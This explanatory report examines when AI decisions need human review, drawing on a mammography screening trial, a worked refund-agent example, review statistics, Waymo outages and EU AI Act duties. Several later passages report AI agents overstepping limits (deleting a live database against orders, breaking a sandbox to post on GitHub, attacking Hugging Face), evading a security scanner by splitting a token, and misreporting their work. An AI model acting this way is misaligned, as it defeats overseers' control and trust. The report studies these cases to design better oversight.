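Few organisations have tested a review rule in a randomised trial. The best example comes from breast cancer screening, where European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were to turn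 on these marks only at the end of their reading.

The supplier had set the scores so that each would cover about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% received a score of 10. Another 0.7% received no score. When the software failed to process an examination, the programme used standard reading instead.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
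| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. But the extra cancers could have been mostly harmless, while the single reader missed dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening missed them.

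Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final analysis in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the whole interval was below that limit, so the new rule passed. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard reading.

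Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval ranges from a substantial reduction to an 18% increase. The trial is good evidence that the new rule was not much worse on this outcome, but it does not establish that the rule reduced interval cancers.

### What MASAI leaves open

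At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial does not show that a screening programme can do without them. Their judgement also kept down the number of women recalled for further tests. The software marked the riskiest 1.2% of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false, and they recalled only 38.9% of them. If the programme had automatically recalled everyone with a risk score of 10, it would have recalled about 3,800 women instead of 1,110.

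The trial also changed more than the rule for second readings, because radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score and the marks. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists more alert to risky examinations and less likely to raise false alarms on the others. Radiologists may have found the extra cancers because of this help, so the trial does not isolate the effect of removing the second reader. It used one AI product and one make of mammography machine in a country with a low recall rate, and none of its analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

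The score is also less helpful for finding cancers that radiologists miss than for flagging those they already detect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the figure for screen-detected cancers to 93.5% but barely changed the one for interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader.

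A Spanish trial went further and counted examinations that the AI scored as low-risk as normal without any human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared this strategy with another on the same 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, the workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit.

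OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 19,917 examinations had no human reader under this strategy. Standard reading found 11 cancers among them, or about one in 1,800. Each examination normally has two readings, so radiologists would need about 3,600 readings to find one of these cancers. The cost rule can compare that work with the benefit of finding a cancer earlier, but a screening programme and the public have to decide what that benefit is worth.

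Eleven is also a minimum, because both strategies could have missed the same cancers. Radiologists read every mammogram in the usual way too, so the trial could not measure how many interval cancers there would have been if the AI strategy had been used alone.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04. This result supports removing readers more strongly than MASAI does, but it doesn't show what happens to the women whose cancers the AI misses. The review advises against averaging these trials because they addressed different questions.

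### Work that should stay with a person for now

Mammography screening is one repeated task, so researchers could test a rule on 100,000 people. Most agents do work that nobody has tested this way. For these agents, the evidence supports keeping a person involved in several situations where the inputs to the cost rule are extreme or unknown.

A person needs to review irreversible actions beforehand, because nobody can undo them afterwards. Wang and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's live database in July 2025, while under his orders to change nothing. He learned of the deletion only after it was complete. In the PocketOS case, the agent took about nine seconds, too little time for someone watching to react.

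Approval works only if people take it seriously, and Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through. An organisation should therefore ask for approval rarely, and only for actions it cannot undo. It can also make more actions reversible. If the retailer holds each payment for a day, a clerk who notices a mistake in the evening can still cancel the payment.

An agent with broad permissions also needs closer control, because one mistake can affect more. Partnership on AI lists agents that choose and combine their own tools, or that keep a memory between sessions, among those that need the most layers of monitoring. Requiring human approval for more actions may not be enough, though, since Amazon's Kiro agent could bypass its approval step.

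The more reliable remedy is to restrict what the agent can access. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company temporarily shut down the service it used to run agents in training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. The retailer could let its agent read orders and propose payments, but allow only a clerk to change a customer's bank details.

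The retailer does not know the agent's failure rate outside the operating conditions, so it cannot apply the cost rule there. The sepsis model's performance, for example, varied widely between hospitals. The retailer should send requests in Polish to a clerk until it has tested the agent on them. Ordinary software can route untested kinds of request by checking the language, the type of order or the version of the refund policy. The retailer should not rely on the agent to detect unfamiliar requests.

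Results that are expensive to verify are harder to handle. The flaws in the AI-written research papers became clear only when people who knew the subject read them. Suppose an expert review costs $200 and catches half of the failures, and each failure costs $1,000. Review is then worth its cost only if the agent fails more than 40% of the time, so the cost rule would let the agent work unreviewed even if it failed a third of the time. But this calculation shows only that review is a poor remedy here. It would probably be better to leave the judgement to a person and give the agent the parts that someone can check cheaply, such as running an experiment or compiling the references.

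Long tasks combine many of these problems, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows. OpenAI reported on 6 September 2026 that a human had intervened at least once in over half of its agents' successful 4-8 hour tasks in the previous six months. The tasks came from OpenAI's own research staff, who use the agents every day.

The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out uncertain outcomes. An intervention could be anything from rescuing a failed attempt to supplying a missing detail, so the figure does not show that half of the tasks would have failed without help. Still, success on tasks of this length usually included some human help, even among expert users, so an organisation that withdraws people on the basis of the success rate alone should expect worse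 results.

OpenAI also reports that success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026, so agents will probably be able to handle longer tasks before they need help. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people decided which research to pursue and whether to release a system.

The retailer can now write its review rule. A first version for the invented agent might look like this:

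| Refund or action | What a person does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign currency, or above $300 | A clerk checks the decision and the amount | Before payment |
| Not in English, or an untested type of order | A clerk decides without the agent | On arrival |
| Change to a customer's bank details | A clerk makes the change | Before any payment |
| New tool or permission for the agent | A manager approves it and the evaluators test it | Before use |
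| All other refunds | Experts check a random sample | Every month |

The retailer used measured failure rates to set the entries for the refund slices. It set the other entries without them, either because it has no measured rate yet or because it cannot undo the action.

### When many cases need a human at once

Human reviewers may be able to handle the cases a review rule sends them on an average day but not on a bad one. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

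Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request human confirmation that a choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the requests spiked. This created a backlog that left some cars waiting too long for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area and sent the cars back to its depots in waves.

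Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they worked during smaller power cuts. They failed when one cause made many cars request help at the same time. Waymo does not say how many requests its staff received or how long the cars waited, so we cannot calculate how many more people it would have needed.

The retailer can calculate this for its own clerks. At five minutes per review, a clerk finishes 12 refunds an hour. Under a simple queueing model with random arrivals, the average time from arrival to decision is

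1 / (12 − arrivals per hour)

At 6 refunds an hour, that is 10 minutes, and at 11 it is an hour. Above 12 an hour, the queue grows for as long as that rate lasts. A clerk who is busy 90% of the time can therefore handle almost no sudden increase in refunds.

Reviewing foreign-currency refunds, about 17 a day, takes less than an hour and a half. If the delivery database fails and the agent correctly hands over all 330 requests that day, reviewing them would take 27.5 hours. Two clerks working seven hours each would finish 168 and leave 162 for the next day. If they hurried instead, they would probably catch fewer failures.

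*To Defer or Not to Defer?* similarly argues that when experts have limited capacity, the cost of handing over a case depends on how busy they are. If delays and complaints from a long queue add $4 to the cost of each review, *r* rises from $2 to $6 and the threshold from 3.3% to 10%. Clerks should then deal with the foreign-currency refunds first and let less risky ones wait.

The rule also has to specify what happens if nobody answers. Holding a refund overnight annoys the customer but does little damage, whereas a car that waits in a junction can block an ambulance. Waymo is giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can act more decisively and request confirmation less often. This is sensible if the cars choose well without confirmation, but any such relaxation of a review rule needs its own evidence. The count of 7,000 crossings does not show how often the cars failed,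 and Waymo does not report how often its staff corrected a car's choice.

The pressure on reviewers may increase even without emergencies. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If people had to watch all this work live, each would spend the whole workday following about three agents.

### Article 14 and Green's criticism

In some fields, the law will require human oversight even where the cost rule does not. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. A retailer's refund agent would probably fall outside it.

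The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

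Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU planned to start most of them in August 2026 but postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

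Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. It examines 41 policies for human oversight of government algorithms and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The requirement can then give officials and the public a false sense of security. It makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame for its mistakes from the agency that chose it to the employee who failed to correct it.

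Green proposes that an agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could then review that evidence before the agency goes ahead.

The low catch rates of Anthropic's testers and of the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions support the first part of Green's criticism. Article 14's requirement that people stay aware of automation bias also looks weak, since wrong advice still misled physicians who had received AI training. But MASAI shows that human oversight can work when an organisation designs it for a specific task and compares it with the alternative. Article 14 could produce that kind of evidence if regulators read "effectively" as a requirement to measure results. If they instead accept a stop button and a training certificate as enough to comply, Green's criticism will fully apply to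 Article 14.

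## Changing the rule when the evidence or the system changes

Under the review rule, clerks check every refund above $300 before payment. Some of these refunds are for expensive items, where a failure costs about $5,000. Suppose the agent decides 200 of these expensive-item refunds a month, and the clerks haven't had to correct one for six months. A manager asks whether the clerks could stop checking them.

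Six months is not nearly enough. By the rule of three, 1,200 reviews without a correction show only that clerks correct fewer than 0.25% of these refunds. Clerks catch 60% of failures, so the agent's failure rate could be as high as about 0.42%. That is about six times the 0.067% rate above which review pays for itself at this price.

### What it takes to remove a review

Bringing the upper bound down to 0.067% would take 4,500 error-free expert checks, or almost two years at 200 refunds a month. Clerks miss 40% of failures, so they would need about 7,500 reviews without a correction, which would take more than three years. If the experts found one error, they would need about 7,100 checks in total to reach the same bound.

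Those 7,500 reviews are evidence about the agent only if planted errors show that the clerks still catch 60% of failures.

The retailer has little reason to try this for these refunds. Stopping the reviews would save $400 a month, but 4,500 expert checks at, say, $10 each would cost $45,000, or more than nine years of savings.

Evidence about ordinary home-currency refunds takes much less work to gather. The upper end of the interval for their failure rate is just above the 3.3% threshold for review. If the experts check another 380 and again find six errors, the upper end falls to about 2.7%. The retailer can then leave these refunds unreviewed with more confidence. It should keep the monthly random sample, because clerks will no longer be reviewing these refunds and correcting errors.

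### How many driverless miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same arithmetic for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

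Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for two harder tasks, in which failures do occur:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

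They concluded that developers could not prove before release, by test-driving alone, that their vehicles were safe, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. Even their figures are optimistic, because they treated the rate for human drivers as known and fixed. Many crashes go unreported, and the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Driverless cars have since covered enough miles to answer part of the question. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas in three categories: crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury. Detecting a 20% reduction in injuries would have taken more miles, but a much larger reduction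 can be detected with fewer.

The comparison does not establish that the cars cause fewer deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would average only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would prove little. The researchers also work for the company they assessed. A crash rate leaves out other failures, such as the cars that blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut.

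### Why a change weakens earlier evidence

The retailer's 4,500 checks would describe the agent that made those decisions. Over two years, its supplier will probably replace the model several times, and the retailer will change the agent's instructions and tools. Different changes weaken different parts of the evidence:

| Change | What it can alter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The failure rate in any slice, and the meaning of a confidence score | The agent converts currencies correctly but misreads photos of damage |
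| New instructions | Decisions that nobody meant to affect | After "keep messages short", the agent leaves out the reason for a refusal |
| New tool | How the agent handles missing or conflicting data | A second delivery database disagrees with the first |
| New permission | The cost of a failure, even if the rate stays the same | A payment limit of $5,000 instead of $500 |

With the higher limit, one wrong payment can cost ten times as much. Review would then pay for itself at a tenth of the old failure rate, even if the agent's decisions are no worse.

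A new model can also improve on one test and get worse on a similar one. OpenAI built a test from an incident in which its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

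The UK government's AI Security Institute compared the same two models in other simulations, looking for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software the target relies on. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. In some tests GPT-6 Astra continued even after being explicitly told that anything not listed was out of bounds.

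The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The tasks differed, so both results can be true. But a company that had seen only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well the new model keeps to its limits in general.

### Comparing the old agent with the new one

The easiest check after a change is to rerun the fixed tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) from earlier rounds of testing. Such tests show whether old failures have come back, but they can miss new ones. For example, Anthropic's original tests showed no decline from its instruction to write less.

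The tests also change. OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration, according to the change log for the model's safety report. It also updated some alignment tests after release and added the model's results on the new versions. Whenever the retailer revises a test, it should run its old agent on the new version too. Otherwise it can't tell whether a new agent scores higher because it is better or because the test is easier.

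The retailer can learn more by running both agents on the same live requests and acting only on the old one's decisions. The experts then need to check only the requests on which the agents disagree. When the agents agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those requests don't affect the difference between their failure rates.

Suppose the agents disagree on 300 of the month's 10,000 refunds. The experts find that only the new agent was right in 180 cases, only the old one in 90, and neither in 30. The new agent therefore made 90 fewer errors across all the month's refunds, 210 instead of 300. With separate random samples, the experts would have to check about 4,800 refunds from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

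The new agent also made 90 errors that the old one did not. If most of them are in one slice, such as gift cards, that slice may now need a clerk even though the agent is better overall. The retailer should also run the old agent twice on some requests, because some of the disagreements will come only from normal variation between runs.

This comparison also can't show what the new agent would do with a customer's answer. If the agent asks for a photo, for example, the customer never sees the question. To find out, the retailer has to let the new agent handle some customers.

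The retailer can start by giving the new agent a random 1% of requests, or 100 refunds a month, and have the experts check them all. If it stops the release at eight or more errors, it has about a 79% chance of stopping an agent that fails 10% of the time, and about a 1% chance of stopping one that fails 3% of the time. An agent that fails 5% of the time would usually get through, so this first stage protects mainly against large problems. The retailer can look for smaller ones when the new agent handles 10% of requests, and then half.

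OpenAI also releases models in stages, but its first users are not a random sample. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying customers and developers in the following days. For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI planned to start with a group of testers. Selecting trusted users limits the harm from misuse, but their results may be a poor guide to how the model will work for everyone else.

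If the retailer cannot run two agents at once, it can restore review for a set period. Having clerks review every refund for a month costs only about $2,000 net if the failure rate is still 3%, and it saves money if the rate has risen above 3.3%. The period should end only when the experts have also checked the planned number of refunds, because a month with few failures may just have had few requests.

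### Why frequent looks overstate safety

The figure of 4,500 checks is valid only if the retailer fixes the number in advance and counts every error. Suppose the retailer instead restarts the count after each error and removes the review after 4,500 correct refunds in a row. If the agent's true failure rate is exactly 0.067%, it has a 5% chance of passing on the first 4,500 checks. The chance of an error-free run that long rises to about 20% over 9,000 checks, and the agent will eventually pass if the retailer keeps going.

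Checking the results every month and stopping when they look good has a similar effect. Suppose the retailer tests at the 5% level whether the failure rate on ordinary refunds is below 3.3%, and repeats the test after each of ten equal batches. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 3.3% would pass at least one of those tests about 17% of the time. The retailer could divide the 5% among the ten tests and run each at the 0.5% level, but it would have to plan the tests in advance.

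*Sequential tests*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allow evaluators to look after every case. They compare how well two failure rates explain the results so far. For the $5,000 refunds, *p*₀ could be the limit of 0.067% and *p*₁ a much better rate that the retailer hopes for, such as 0.01%. After *n* checks with *k* errors, the retailer calculates

ratio = (*p*₁ / *p*₀)^*k* × ((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀))^(*n* − *k*)

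Each correct refund raises the ratio slightly, and each error cuts it by 85%. The retailer removes the review if the ratio reaches 20. If the true failure rate is at or above the limit, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the retailer checks it.

Without any errors, the ratio reaches 20 after about 5,300 checks, so being able to look at the results at any time requires about 800 extra checks. Each error adds about 3,350 checks.

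The test has to restart whenever the agent changes, which gives a team another way to pass by luck. Suppose a team changes the instructions after every failed test and tries up to 20 versions, all exactly at the limit. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team should record how many versions it tried and test the one that passed again, using new refunds.

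### When to tighten the rule

The retailer needs less evidence to restore a review than to remove one, because an unnecessary review usually costs some of a clerk's time, while a missing one can cost $5,000. It should write down the triggers before it needs them:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Before the retailer relaxes the rule again |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $5,000 to the wrong customer | A clerk approves every payment of that size | Engineers fix the cause, and the experts start a new count |
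| The monthly control chart gives an alarm | Experts check more refunds and split them by slice | New checks show that the failure rate has fallen |
| Clerks catch 30 of 100 planted errors instead of 60 | Each clerk gets fewer refunds, and the agent a lower payment limit | Clerks catch enough new planted errors |
| Requests in Polish reach the agent | Software sends them to a clerk | Evaluators test the agent in Polish |

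A fall in the catch rate needs a different response from the other triggers. When clerks catch a smaller share of failures, review is worth its cost in fewer cases, so following the cost rule would reduce review just when more failures are getting through. Sending clerks more refunds to review could lower the catch rate further. The retailer has to improve the review itself or reduce what the agent can do without review.

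A trigger also has to lead to action quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The refund agent would decide about 34 requests in that time, but an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds needs an automatic stop.

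### A long-horizon model, paused and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew, changed and restored an internal model that can work on a problem for very long periods. Staff had limited, monitored access to the model and saw failures that the company's existing tests had not covered.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results from a public programming challenge only to Slack, the company's chat system. The challenge's rules asked participants to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method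 and used it in record-setting entries.

In another case, a security scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, and it wrote explicitly that this was to get around the scanner. A reviewer who judged each step separately could have approved them all.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that covers the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has checked it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and on 20 July 2026 reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

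The order of these steps is sound, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed or how many sessions have run since, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The replays also did not always reproduce the original behaviour. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it did no damage because it timed out. A severity rating should reflect the damage such a command could do if it worked.

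### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, says the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done.

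Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that training a model to be less likely to give up can also make it less likely to stop at a boundary. A single average score could have hidden this trade-off, since more finished tasks would have offset more overstepped limits. OpenAI evidently treated staying within limits as a separate requirement. But the press accounts give neither the failure rates nor the level OpenAI required, so readers cannot tell how far the model fell short.

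OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access.

GPT-6.2 still seems to have problems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, but the comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on the shelved model. An organisation whose reviewers rely on the agent's own summaries should measure their catch rate again before it switches.

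OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, good results before release are weaker evidence for removing a review, and checks of live work matter more.

### Monitoring and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. Some of the data may have to come from the organisations that use the system.

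Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

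The provider must also investigate and correct the problem, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who wants to replace a faulty model immediately may therefore have to wait until the provider has reported the problem.

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they follow the same postponed dates as Article 14: 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

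The time limit for reporting starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a failure can go unreported for as long as nobody finds it. Whether Article 73 works will therefore depend heavily on how actively providers look for failures under Article 72.
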